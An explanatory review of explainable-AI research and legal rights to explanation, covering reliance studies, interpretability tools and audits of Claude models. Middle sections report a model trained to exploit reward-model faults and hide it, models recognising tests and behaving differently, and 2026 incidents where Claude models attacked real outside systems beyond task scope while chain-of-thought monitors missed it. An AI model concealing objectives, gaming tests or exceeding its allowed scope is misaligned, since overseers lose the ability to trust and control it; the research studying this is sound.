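Another experiment found little benefit from heatmaps, even with a model that had not been deliberately biased. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes how 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw an AI prediction, and to 88.5% when they also saw a heatmap, but the further gain was not significant.

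### Conflicting results in 2026

Language models can now explain their answers in fluent prose, which may be easier to use than highlighted words or coloured patches. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 80 people ten LSAT questions each, with advice from ChatGPT-5. By design, the advice was right on six questions and wrong on four. One group saw only the model's answer. The others also saw its explanation, the probability it assigned to each option, or an argument taken from Bansal and colleagues' experiment.

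| What people saw | Agreed with right advice | Corrected wrong advice | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and human-written argument | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The model's explanations made people more likely to accept its answers when they were right and overrule them when they were wrong. Only the people who saw explanations were more accurate than the model, which scored 60%, and they still failed to correct more than half of the model's errors.

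Each group had only 20 people, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The paper gives identical test statistics for error correction and overall accuracy, so at least one set is probably a copying mistake. The improvement in overall accuracy is very large, but a bigger study is needed to determine how much of it comes from catching errors.

Cohen and colleagues found nothing similar with visual puzzles, in which people worked out the missing panel of a pattern. In one experiment, 27 people answered each puzzle three times: alone, after seeing the AI's answer, and after seeing an explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the answer, and was 48.8% after they saw the explanation. Their confidence, on a five-point scale, barely changed when they saw the answer but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 when they saw the explanation. In a second experiment, people who read a language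 model's explanations corrected 16.2% of its wrong answers, while people who saw probabilities corrected 37.5%, though this difference could have been due to chance.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) found that explanations made people more likely to follow a model's right advice but didn't significantly change how often they overrode its wrong advice. They asked 240 people to judge whether used cars on a German website were reasonably priced or overpriced. GPT-5.1 gave advice based on photographs and technical details, and the researchers chose the cars so that its advice was right 75% of the time. Explanations raised the share of right advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%, while the share of wrong advice that they overrode went from 40.0% to 37.7%.

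The researchers count this as an increase in appropriate reliance, which they measure by the share of correct decisions. That share rose from about 62% to 65%. Mishra and colleagues recognise that the measure has the weakness shown in the worked example, and they warn against reading the result as evidence that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

They also tested a different kind of openness, showing people separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the technical details. When the two verdicts agreed, people followed more of the right advice but overrode less of the wrong advice. Agreement seemed to reassure them, but the researchers had made sure that the advice was no more accurate when the verdicts agreed than when they differed.

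Results in the wider literature are just as mixed. Among the studies Raees and Papangelis reviewed, attempts to improve appropriate reliance, by explanations or other means, helped in seven, did harm in five and had no clear effect in six.

### Can the user check the explanation?

One likely reason for the differences is that some explanations are easier to check than others. An LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader can compare each step of an explanation with the text and notice where the reasoning fails. Someone assessing a car's price can confirm that the car has done 90,000 kilometres, but needs to know the market to judge whether that makes it overpriced. Mishra and colleagues cite research that found that people's ability to verify a claim themselves predicts their reliance better than the presence of an explanation does.

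Checking a model also requires an explanation that makes a definite claim. A heatmap shows which parts of an image influenced a model, but the clinicians had to work out what the model had detected there and why that would suggest pneumonia. They would probably have found it easier to reject a written claim that the patient had pneumonia because of weak bones, although Jabbour and colleagues didn't test this.

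Although everything needed to solve the visual puzzles was on the screen, people working alone got only 24.6% of them right in the second experiment. Someone who can't solve a puzzle will often be unable to tell whether an explanation of it is sound, even with all the evidence in view. The two tasks also used different models (Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the puzzle explanations), so the quality of the explanations may account for part of the difference in results.

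Ease of checking doesn't explain why Bansal and colleagues found no overall benefit on LSAT questions. Their comparison group saw the model's confidence, which might have left less for explanations to add, but probabilities didn't improve accuracy in Cohen and colleagues' study either. A better clue is that the human-written arguments helped much less there than the model's own explanations. These arguments were at most two sentences long, and the researchers wrote the best case they could for the wrong answers. A longer explanation gives a reader more steps to test and perhaps more chances to see a mistake, but nobody has compared long and short explanations of the same wrong answers.

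Explaining a model's wrong prediction can help someone reach the right answer. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension of radiology*, people who had misread a report sometimes corrected themselves after seeing an explanation of a prediction that was also wrong. The explanation seems to have made them reconsider the case.

Explanations that help in this way give people evidence about the case, whether or not they describe the model. Cohen and colleagues didn't test whether ChatGPT-5's explanations matched its computation, and their participants didn't need to know, because a sound argument supports an answer even if the model didn't use it to reach that answer. But an unfaithful explanation doesn't help people predict how the model will behave on the next question, so it can improve a decision without giving anyone a reason to trust the model.

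People who can't check an explanation may do better to always accept the model's advice. Participants in Mishra and colleagues' study overrode the advice in 30.5% of cases, and they were wrong to do so about twice as often as they were right. They would have been right 75% of the time if they had accepted all of it, a higher rate than any group achieved. Always accepting the advice would make sense for car prices, but it would defeat the purpose of having a clinician check a model that might be biased.

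### Is interpretability needed for trust?

Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, argues that interpretability is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust, and that people instead need to be able to run a model as often as they like on any data they like. Using Jacovi and colleagues' idea of a contract, Shen treats trust as a prediction that the model will behave as the contract specifies. Shen reasons that anyone who can run the model at will can observe its behaviour, so they can evaluate it without seeing inside it. Shen points out that doctors already trust electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work.

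Shen argues that knowing how a model works often isn't enough to know when to trust it, because that knowledge often doesn't let people predict what the model will do. Programmers can check a short program by reading it, but they test a long one by running it. Shen limits this claim to "many real problems" and accepts that internal knowledge can be enough when the model and the contract are simple, as with the lender's formula.

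The apartment experiments support the claim that interpretability is not sufficient, since people who could see how the model worked and predict its output still failed to correct its mistakes. Interpretability also seems unnecessary where researchers can measure the outcome that matters, as they did in the Swedish mammography trial.

Shen's argument is harder to apply to the pneumonia models, because the hospital records couldn't show what would happen to patients at home. Even so, running a black box can reveal a lot. The team could have given a neural network the same patient twice, first without asthma and then with it, and seen the predicted risk fall. Trying this for each of the 46 facts about a patient would have been easy, but testing combinations would have taken far more work, since there are 1,035 pairs of facts and 15,180 sets of three. Shen concedes that evaluating a model by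 running it can take enormous effort, and that interpretability can reduce the data needed and help when people can't state the contract precisely.

Comparing the model's output for a patient with and without asthma also gives a simple explanation of that output, and LIME works in much the same way. Shen's argument is therefore best read as a claim that people don't need to see inside a model, though they may still need explanations of some kind.

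The argument also applies better to people who choose a model than to people who use its advice. A hospital can test a model on thousands of past cases before buying it. But a clinician with one patient needs to know whether this prediction is right, and rerunning the model on the same X-ray will produce the same prediction. Patients and loan applicants usually can't run the model, so they have to trust the people who tested it.

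Those people may get more from an explanation than users do. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues knew from their model's weights how much it added to an apartment's price for each bathroom, so they could design apartments that it would misprice.

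## Can explanations find what is wrong with a model?

Developers often already know that some of a model's outputs are wrong, and need to know why to fix the model. Unlike clinicians and other users, they can also change the model and run it again.

### From a failure to its cause

To debug a trained model, a developer ideally notices a failure, guesses at a cause, looks for that cause inside the model, changes it, and checks whether the behaviour changes. Suppose a lender's neural network rejects a surprising number of reliable borrowers from one town, and a developer suspects that it penalises the town's postcode. The developer trains a probe, which is a small classifier, to predict the postcode from the network's activations. The probe is correct nearly every time, so the network carries information about the postcode.

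The network may carry information about the postcode without using it, and refuse these applicants because incomes in the town are low. Sharkey and colleagues count this among the field's open problems, since probes detect correlations, not causes. The developer can test whether the postcode matters by replacing its activations with those for another town's postcode and running the same applications again. The postcode mattered if the refusals stop, but if they continue, the developer's explanation probably just fitted the known facts. Such explanations are easy to come up with, so it is more informative to predict what a change will do, because the prediction can turn out to be wrong.

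The test can mislead researchers. Any large disturbance can alter a network's output, so researchers compare the change they care about with a random change of the same size. A change that has no effect can also be misleading, because other parts of the network can compensate for the part that researchers disable. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team lists this "self-repair" among the obstacles it has met.

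### Heatmaps and the horse detector

The best-known success of this kind involves an image classifier that was good at recognising horses. In 2019 Lapuschkin and colleagues, in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, made heatmaps of its decisions. On many of the horse photographs, the heatmaps highlighted a copyright tag in the corner. About a fifth of the horse photographs in the dataset had this tag, in both the training and test sets, so, as with the asthma pattern in the pneumonia records, the model's accuracy did not reveal the problem.

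Lapuschkin and colleagues then removed the tag from a photograph of a horse, and the classifier no longer recognised the horse. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a car, the classifier labelled the car a horse.

The tag was easy to find with a heatmap because it was visible, stayed in one place and obviously had nothing to do with horses. Adebayo and colleagues spent several years testing how heatmaps and similar explanations perform in less favourable conditions. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), they replaced a trained network's parameters with random numbers, layer by layer. A network with random parameters has learned nothing, so an explanation of its output should look very different from an explanation of the trained network's output. Some methods passed this test, but the heatmaps from guided backpropagation, a popular method, barely changed. They looked much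 like the output of a program that traces the edges in a picture. A heatmap that outlines a bird can therefore seem to explain why a network recognised the bird, even if it barely depends on what the network has learned.

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo and colleagues deliberately planted faults in networks. Several explanation methods could reveal that a network was relying on the background of a picture, but they were little use for finding training images with the wrong labels. When asked to judge whether a model was fit to use, people relied mostly on its predictions rather than the heatmaps.

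The most discouraging results came in 2022, in *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. Adebayo and colleagues trained networks to depend on an irrelevant signal, such as a tag, a stripe or a slight blur, and tested whether explanations would reveal it to a user who didn't already know about it. They often didn't, especially when the signal was a blur, which has no location for a heatmap to highlight. Some explanations also suggested that a network depended on a signal it didn't use. These methods can help a developer check for a suspected problem, but they are much less useful for finding one that the developer doesn't already suspect.

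### A planted objective

This difficulty is worse for language models, because a model that writes fluent text can go wrong in far more ways than a horse detector. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues planted a fault in a language model and asked four teams to work out what was wrong, without telling them anything about the fault.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how Marks and colleagues planted a hidden objective in a language model. Developers often train language models with the help of a reward model, a second model that scores answers in place of human raters. Marks and colleagues invented a research paper which claimed that all reward models share 52 faults, such as a liking for recipes that contain chocolate and a dislike of advice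 to see a doctor. They trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents about this paper, then trained it to exploit 47 of the faults and conceal that it was doing so. The resulting model had dozens of odd habits that served a single objective, which was to write whatever a reward model would score highly. It also exploited faults from the list that it had never been rewarded for exploiting, so it had learned something more general than 47 separate habits.

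Three of the four teams found the objective. These three teams could inspect the model's parameters and training data, while the fourth could only converse with the model. The successful teams searched the data, tried to get the model to reveal the objective, and used sparse autoencoders, which break an activation down into units from a large set. Only a few units are active at once, and they often correspond to recognisable concepts.

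It is hard to say how much the teams gained from looking inside the model. Anyone who searches the training documents for "reward model" finds the invented paper almost immediately. Bricken and colleagues later gave the same task to AI agents and found that a sparse autoencoder helped only if its training data included the documents about the paper. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspect that the autoencoder may then work as a complicated search engine for incriminating data. That would be a serious limitation, because a real hidden objective might come from a few documents among billions, or from no particular document.

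### Turning activations into text

A natural language autoencoder uses two networks, which both start as copies of the model under study. The first turns the activation at one layer, for one word or part of a word, into a few short paragraphs, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from these paragraphs alone. The researcher doesn't need to supply a list of concepts or a question.

The reconstruction error is the sum of the squared differences between the original numbers and the rebuilt ones. Training adjusts the second network directly to make this error smaller, and rewards the first network for writing paragraphs that lead to a small error. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as a score:

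score = 1 − (average error of the rebuilt activations) ÷ (average error from always guessing the mean activation)

If guessing the mean gives an average error of 0.50 and the rebuilt activations give 0.15, the score is 1 − 0.15 ÷ 0.50 = 0.7. A perfect reconstruction would score 1. The autoencoders for three Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

The score doesn't measure whether the text is true, or even readable. In some early experiments the text degenerated into gibberish while the score kept rising. To prevent this, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and describe what a language model must be "thinking about" where each snippet stopped. They then trained the first network to produce similar descriptions from activations, before training it on the score. The finished texts therefore read like accounts of a model's thinking partly because the network was trained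 on Claude's guesses about that thinking. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

They also tested whether the two networks were using the texts as a private code. Paraphrasing the texts, shuffling their points or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly, so the useful information seems to be in the meaning of the words. This result doesn't answer Šekrst and Geld's objection that a description can identify an activation without explaining anything, and researchers have to intervene on the model to answer it.

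The second network makes this convenient because it can turn edited text back into activations. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ends with "grab it". At the end of that line, before the model began the second, the text already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "carrots" to "cheese", converted both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation. When the added difference was large enough, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit" and most often ended it with "mouse" or "house". Only about half the attempts worked, and some produced odd lines such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

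An edit that contains the word "mouse" might just make the model more likely to write "mouse". A second experiment avoided this problem. The model's instructions stated that even numbers would earn a reward, and the user asked for a random odd number. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, although the texts did. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the texts and applied the difference, the model gave odd numbers much more often. A random change was less effective. The edit contained no numbers, so it must have affected something that influenced the model's choice of number. However, small changes to the prompt altered the original behaviour, and the researchers could not reproduce it with the public version of the model.

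### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used the method on Opus 4.6 before releasing the model, and the clearest success was finding a fault that nobody would have thought to look for. Early versions sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case, a distressed user mentioned vodka and the model replied in Russian. The texts referred to Russian well before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed the word to "champagne", so "vodka" probably didn't cause the switch. In five such conversations, each with a different language, the texts kept mentioning the language the model was about to use and hardly ever mentioned any other.

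The model seemed fixated on the idea that the user was really a speaker of another language. That made the researchers suspect that some training examples paired a user message translated into English with a reply left in the original language. They searched for such examples and found them. The texts had led them to a specific prediction that they could check independently. Retraining the model on corrected data would be a more direct test, but the prediction was precise enough to make coincidence unlikely.

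An investigation can also clear a model of a worse suspicion. In a second case, researchers gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer is 491 and rigged its calculator to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy, which might look like deception. According to the texts, it had worked out 491 before using the calculator and then relied on its own answer. References to deception appeared only at the point where it wrote the number, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think the model was registering the mismatch and had not planned to mislead anyone. They checked the first part of this account with a different method, tracing how units in a sparse autoencoder affect the output, and found that a unit for numbers ending in 91 had outweighed one for numbers ending in 92. Their explanation of the references to deception remains an interpretation.

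The audit also looked for signs that the model recognised when it was being tested. If a model behaves well only when it detects a test, its test results don't show how it behaves otherwise. Anthropic reports such signs in 16% of cases in a test of whether Claude does damage while writing code, although Claude never mentioned a test. The figure was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a common set of programming problems, and below 1% in ordinary conversations on Anthropic's website.

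Nobody can check these percentages against what the model "really" believed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead made the model more or less likely to recognise a test and checked whether the measure changed accordingly. When they rewrote the prompts for eleven tests to look more like real requests, the measure fell or stayed the same in all eleven. It also rose when they pushed the model's activations towards a pattern for being tested, and fell when they pushed them away from it. These results are good evidence that the measure tracks something real, but we can infer little from them about how common it is. The researchers counted a conversation if any one of 50 randomly chosen words gave a positive result, so checking more words would have raised the figures. In a test where the model could blackmail an engineer, they detected suspicion in the activations less often than the model expressed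 it in writing.

### How often the method succeeds, and how it fails

Marks and colleagues' model is a harder test because the right answer is known. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had an AI agent investigate it with different sets of tools. Without access to the training data, the agent found the hidden objective 12% to 15% of the time when it used natural language autoencoders, and less than 3% of the time when it didn't, even with other interpretability tools. The autoencoder's training data did not include the documents about the invented paper, so it wasn't retrieving them.

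The improvement is large in relative terms, but the best of these agents still failed at least 85% of the time. When the agents could search only the collection of documents that contained the invented paper, searching worked well by itself and the autoencoder added nothing. The autoencoder raised their success rate when they could search all the training data, where they tended to look in the wrong part. It helped them connect the model's odd habits to their common cause, but it didn't significantly help them find more of the habits. The results also depended on which layer the autoencoder was trained on, and auditors of a real model would not know in advance which layer to choose. The output of an autoencoder trained on a later layer referred to particular habits but never to the idea of exploiting reward models.

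The texts also contain many false statements, which did not become rarer as training went on. For instance, one text mentioned a phrase about wearing a white jacket that did not occur in the conversation. Errors like this are easy to catch because the researcher can check what the model was reading. Claims about the general theme are right more often than claims about details, so a text might correctly identify a passage as Korean history but name a chronicle that the passage never mentions. Claims that recur over several neighbouring words are also more reliable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use both patterns as rules of thumb when they read texts about a model's reasoning, but there they have no original to compare the texts with and can only guess whether the rules hold.

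One problem with natural language autoencoders is that the network that writes the explanations is itself a black box. It could infer things that the activation doesn't contain and include them in the explanation. Probes and sparse autoencoders do much simpler arithmetic, so they are less likely to add information in this way. Natural language autoencoders also need a lot of computation. They write about 500 tokens (words or parts of words) for every token they explain, so researchers can't practically apply them to the whole of a conversation longer than about 10,000 tokens.

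### Investigating the 2026 incidents

In 2026 Anthropic investigated failures it had not staged. During cybersecurity tests, Claude models had broken into real computer systems belonging to outsiders. In each test, the model was told to retrieve a secret from a fictional target and that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected. In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used login details leaked by one of them to get into a security company's database.

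Anthropic first said in July that the models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. The models had repeatedly written this in their chains of thought. In September Anthropic withdrew the explanation, saying it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said it believed.

By then the investigators had tried several other methods. They showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident separately, and the copies judged that 79% of it came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled incoming evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions. So the model could recognise the evidence as real, but something about the situation kept it from doing so.

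The most informative method was to go back to a chosen point in the record, edit what the model saw, and let it continue. Just before Mythos 5 committed to uploading the package, the investigators added signs that the internet was real. This raised the share of reruns in which the model acknowledged that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. Yet it took actions outside the test environment in about 45% of reruns, with or without the added signs. If a mistaken belief had been the main cause, correcting it should have changed the behaviour. The model gave up that way of uploading the package only when a message stated outright that the target was a live host on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of reruns.

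Another edit suggested a different cause, namely that the model continued largely because it was already under way. The investigators inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, 55% when it had taken one further turn after the reminder, and 40% when it had taken three.

Looking inside the model added less evidence. The investigators examined 234 actions in which Mythos 5 explicitly called its surroundings simulated, and for 44 of them (19%) the natural language autoencoder produced text indicating that the surroundings were real. A second tool found patterns associated with words like "perhaps" slightly more often in such passages than in comparable ones (11.6% against 8.2%). When the model answered questions about what it was doing, some of the autoencoder's texts described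 it as "building a justification for continuing". The model was then writing out an argument for why it could continue, so these texts may only describe what anyone could read in its output. Anthropic calls the internal evidence weakly suggestive, which seems about right.

A single record can't show whether a model's behaviour was typical, but reruns can help. In another incident, an unreleased research model stopped attacking a real company after recognising its name. When investigators reran the record from that point, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, which makes it harder to see the incident as an honest mistake by a model with good judgment. In a separate incident, the UK's AI Security Institute tested Mythos 5 with internet access deliberately switched on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model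 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, so a full explanation would also have to account for the other 34.

These experiments show what would have stopped the model, but not how it came to behave this way. Anthropic searched the model's training data and found no definitive cause. It did find examples of the same slanted reasoning during training, but they didn't become more frequent as training continued, whereas one would expect them to if training had rewarded them. Adding more training exercises aimed at good behaviour made the slanted reasoning less common, but that doesn't mean a lack of such exercises had caused it.

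The investigators had reservations about their reruns as well. The edited records could not reproduce the original conditions perfectly, and the model could see its earlier misbehaviour at the start of each rerun, which may have encouraged more of it. Anthropic says it trusts the chain of thought and the model's answers to questions most, because researchers have the most experience of interpreting them. The reruns nevertheless seem to be better evidence of what caused the behaviour, since the chain of thought had misled Anthropic in July. When Anthropic tried out a new monitoring system that reads chains of thought, the system also missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led it to conclude that nothing real was at stake.

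### Two teams change course

The two best-known industrial teams in this field once hoped to take a network apart completely and describe how all its pieces work together, which is much more ambitious than helping with particular faults. Google DeepMind's team gave this up as its main aim during 2025 and explained why in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team was disappointed by its own and other people's progress towards complete explanation, and most existing methods struggled with the behaviour that now matters most, that of large models working through long tasks.

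For much of 2024, one team judged sparse autoencoders by how accurately they could rebuild a model's activations from a small number of units. The error went down, but nobody could say what a given error meant or how low it had to be. The team learned more by trying to use the units. For example, it had predicted that a classifier built from them would work better on unfamiliar data, but this was largely false. It still found the units good for discovering unexpected things inside a model, but concluded that researchers who already know what they are looking for do better to collect examples of it.

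The team now wants researchers to choose a task with a checkable result and try the simplest method first. Its favourite example comes from Anthropic, where Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misbehaviour in tests had dropped to zero because the model had become good at recognising them. Anthropic's researchers compared the model's activations on a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a pattern for being tested. When they subtracted that pattern while the model worked, it misbehaved about 8% of the time. Sparse autoencoders, after years of work by many people, did no better than this subtraction. The researchers repaired the test with only a very incomplete idea of what was going on in the model.

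Natural language autoencoders are open to the same criticism as sparse ones, because they are also trained to have a low reconstruction error. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then tested them on one of the tasks the DeepMind team recommends, which uses Marks and colleagues' model.

In the discussion below *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one reader objected to the change, arguing that important discoveries usually come from open-ended curiosity and that neither Newton nor Darwin could have predicted what their theories would be good for. Another replied that the great majority of progress comes from modest steps. The DeepMind team doesn't want everyone to stop pursuing complete explanation. It calls this one bet among several, but thinks an additional researcher would probably achieve more elsewhere.

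How complete an explanation needs to be depends on its purpose. A developer fixing a fault needs to find one cause, and a partial view of the model may be enough. An auditor trying to show that a model has no hidden objective would have to be confident of finding one if it were there. Suppose that one model in ten has a hidden objective, and that an auditor detects it 15% of the time and never raises a false alarm. Among 1,000 models, 100 have a hidden objective and the auditor misses 85 of them. So 985 models pass the audit, and 85 of those, or 8.6%, have a hidden objective. Since the rate was 10% before the audit, a pass is only weak evidence that a model has no hidden objective. If the auditor does find one, however, the developer learns a great deal.

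Anthropic's team announced a similar change on 3 December 2026. Lindsey explains that the team had long aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, but now favours work that is likely to improve safety immediately or within six to 18 months. One reason is the demand for investigations like those into the cybersecurity incidents. Another is that models are getting better at reasoning without writing it down, so monitors that read only a model's words may miss more. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but translating activations into text has worked well enough that Anthropic already runs monitors based on it on models in use. The team does not yet consider these monitors reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

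## Why do the law and the public ask for explanations?

People who are refused a loan by a model want to know the grounds for the refusal and whether those grounds are legal. If the lender marks applicants down for living in a certain district, an accurate account of its formula would show them this, and they would then need to know whether the law allows it. People may also ask whether the system is designed for a purpose they would accept. A lender could use the term "credit scoring" for a model that picks the borrowers most likely to repay or for one that picks the most profitable borrowers.

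These questions are about societal alignment, which is agreement between what an AI system does and the rules and values of the society it acts in. Nobody can write all these rules and values into a training goal, which is the incompleteness that Doshi-Velez and Kim describe. An explanation can help people find out whether a system conflicts with them, but it doesn't correct the system.

### One decision or the whole system

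Explaining one decision can tell an applicant why a lender refused them, but judging whether the lender treats people fairly requires looking at thousands of decisions, because any one of them may look reasonable. Smith (2025), in *If transparency is the solution, are we really addressing the problems*, gives the example of an algorithm that denies someone benefits. An explanation might state which facts counted against that person without revealing that the data were biased or that a private vendor had influenced the system. Smith adds that when several public bodies and companies build a system together, each makes only some of the choices, so an explanation of the outcome may not show who is responsible for it.

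Evidence about a whole system can miss an error in one person's case. A regulator might establish that a lender refuses equally creditworthy men and women at the same rate, but this wouldn't help an applicant whose file wrongly records two missed payments. The main legal rights to an explanation are for people like this applicant.

### What a refused customer can demand in Europe

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the European Union's main law on personal data. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. A company that relies on a contract or consent must still let the person ask for a human to intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision.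 Article 15 entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. Academics argued for years about whether these provisions gave people a right to an explanation.

The case that settled the argument began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract on the basis of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. When CK asked how the company had reached its assessment, it replied that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally and claimed that the rest was a trade secret. According to the Viennese court that later heard the case, the score disclosed to CK indicated very good credit, although the actual assessment had found her unable to afford €10 a month. The company's explanation was therefore probably unfaithful to the actual assessment, and CK could suspect this only because the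 explanation contradicted the refusal.

The Court of Justice of the European Union, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), ruled that people in CK's position have "a genuine right to an explanation". The company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, clearly enough for the person to understand which of their data it used. People need this information to contest the decision, so a complex formula or a detailed description of every step isn't enough. A company can't refuse by claiming that its system is too complicated to explain.

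The court came close to endorsing counterfactual explanations. It said that for profiling like CK's, a national court could find it sufficient to tell the person to what extent different data would have changed the result. The first lender's applicant would then learn that one fewer missed payment, or an income of 55,000, would have secured the loan. But a single counterfactual covers only the fact it changes, and the person must also be able to understand which data the company used. A cautious lender would list the data and give more than one counterfactual.

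The judgment doesn't discuss feature attribution. An attribution lists which data counted and by how much, so it could meet the standard if an ordinary person could understand it. To be understood, "Missed payments: −6" would need a sentence about the average applicant. The requirement to explain the procedure "actually applied" is a bigger obstacle. LIME's weights come from a simple model that imitates the original, so a company that presented them as its procedure would be describing something it hadn't used. The court didn't say how close an approximation has to be.

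The Court of Justice also had to consider how anyone could check the explanation. The Viennese court's expert thought the company should disclose its formula, the values it had given CK, and a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule over about a year. The Court of Justice instead ruled that a company that believes the information includes trade secrets or other people's data must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which decides case by case how much the person may see. It also ruled that Austria could not keep a law that generally let trade secrets override the right of access.

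This arrangement is sensible because, as Jacovi and Goldberg argue, people can't tell from reading an explanation whether it is faithful. Somebody with access to the system has to check. But the person affected then depends on officials who have the time and expertise to do so, and the process can be slow. An Austrian court found in CK's favour in October 2019, and more than five years later judges were still working out what the company had to tell her.

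### When a person makes the final decision

The right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* applies to decisions a machine makes alone. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the court held that a score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies on it heavily. The rule may still not cover an applicant if a loan officer seriously considers the score alongside other evidence.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers many of these cases. According to the text published by the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*, it applies when an organisation bases a decision on output from certain high-risk AI systems and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The person can then demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision.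 The high-risk list includes systems for assessing creditworthiness and for use in employment and education. According to an opinion piece from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, the article is likely to have limited practical effect alongside the GDPR because it covers only high-risk systems. The article also doesn't apply where other EU law already provides the same right.

It is not entirely clear whether people can use Article 86 yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main obligations for high-risk systems of this kind from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The postponement covers the first three sections of the act's third chapter, and Article 86 is in the ninth chapter. Under the amended timetable, which Holistic AI reproduces in *Article 113*, everything without a special date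 has applied since 2 August 2026, and on that wording Article 86 is already in force. But the postponement also covers the rules that define which systems are high-risk, so a lender could argue that no system legally counts as high-risk before December 2027, and a court may have to decide.

Article 86 requires an explanation of the organisation's decision and of the part the system played in it. Attributions and counterfactuals describe the model's output, so neither would satisfy the article on its own. Suppose a loan officer sees a score of 2, phones the applicant's employer and then refuses the loan. The applicant should learn whether the score was the reason for the refusal or only for the call. An attribution could help explain the score, but the officer would have to explain the rest of the decision.

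BEUC, which represents consumer organisations from more than 30 European countries, argues for a much broader reading in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026). It says that an explanation should let people identify breaches of the act, such as biased data or a lack of human oversight, because a right to complain is of little use to people who don't know what to complain about. It also wants organisations to explain significant decisions without being asked, and to give reasons if they refuse a request. The connection with complaints is convincing, but an explanation given to one applicant would rarely contain good evidence of biased data. Finding that evidence requires comparing the applicant with others, which a regulator is better placed to do.

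### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American lenders had to explain credit refusals long before neural networks became a concern. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant the specific principal reasons or tell them that they can ask for these. Saying that the applicant failed to reach the required score isn't enough. The reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered, so they must be faithful as well as clear. Amodei, in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), cites mortgage assessment as an area where a legal duty to explain decisions prevents lenders from adopting opaque models.

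A feature attribution suits this rule well. The official commentary on Regulation B describes two acceptable ways to choose the reasons, and both resemble attribution. A lender can pick the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of all applicants, or furthest below the average of those who only just passed.

The choice can change the reasons a lender gives, because an attribution depends on whom the applicant is compared with. The first lender's refused applicant lost points for both income and missed payments when compared with the average applicant. If applicants who only just pass typically have one missed payment and the same income as this applicant, the lender could list income as a reason when comparing with the average applicant, but not when comparing with those who only just pass.

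A counterfactual fits the American rule less well. An income of 55,000 would have secured the loan, but saying so leaves out missed payments, which lowered this applicant's score more than income did under either method. The rule also doesn't require a lender to say what would have changed the result. The commentary allows a lender to name a factor, such as length of residence, without saying how it counted against the applicant. The answer suggested by the European court would therefore give the applicant a better idea of what to change than the American notice, which identifies the factors that mattered.

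### Explanations that discourage appeals

A study by researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin suggests that explanations can make it harder for people to stand up for themselves, although all these rules assume that they help. According to a press release on ResponseSource, *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions* (2026), 859 adults in the UK imagined that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. One group received no explanation, another learned how the AI worked, and a third learned how it had reached its recommendation.

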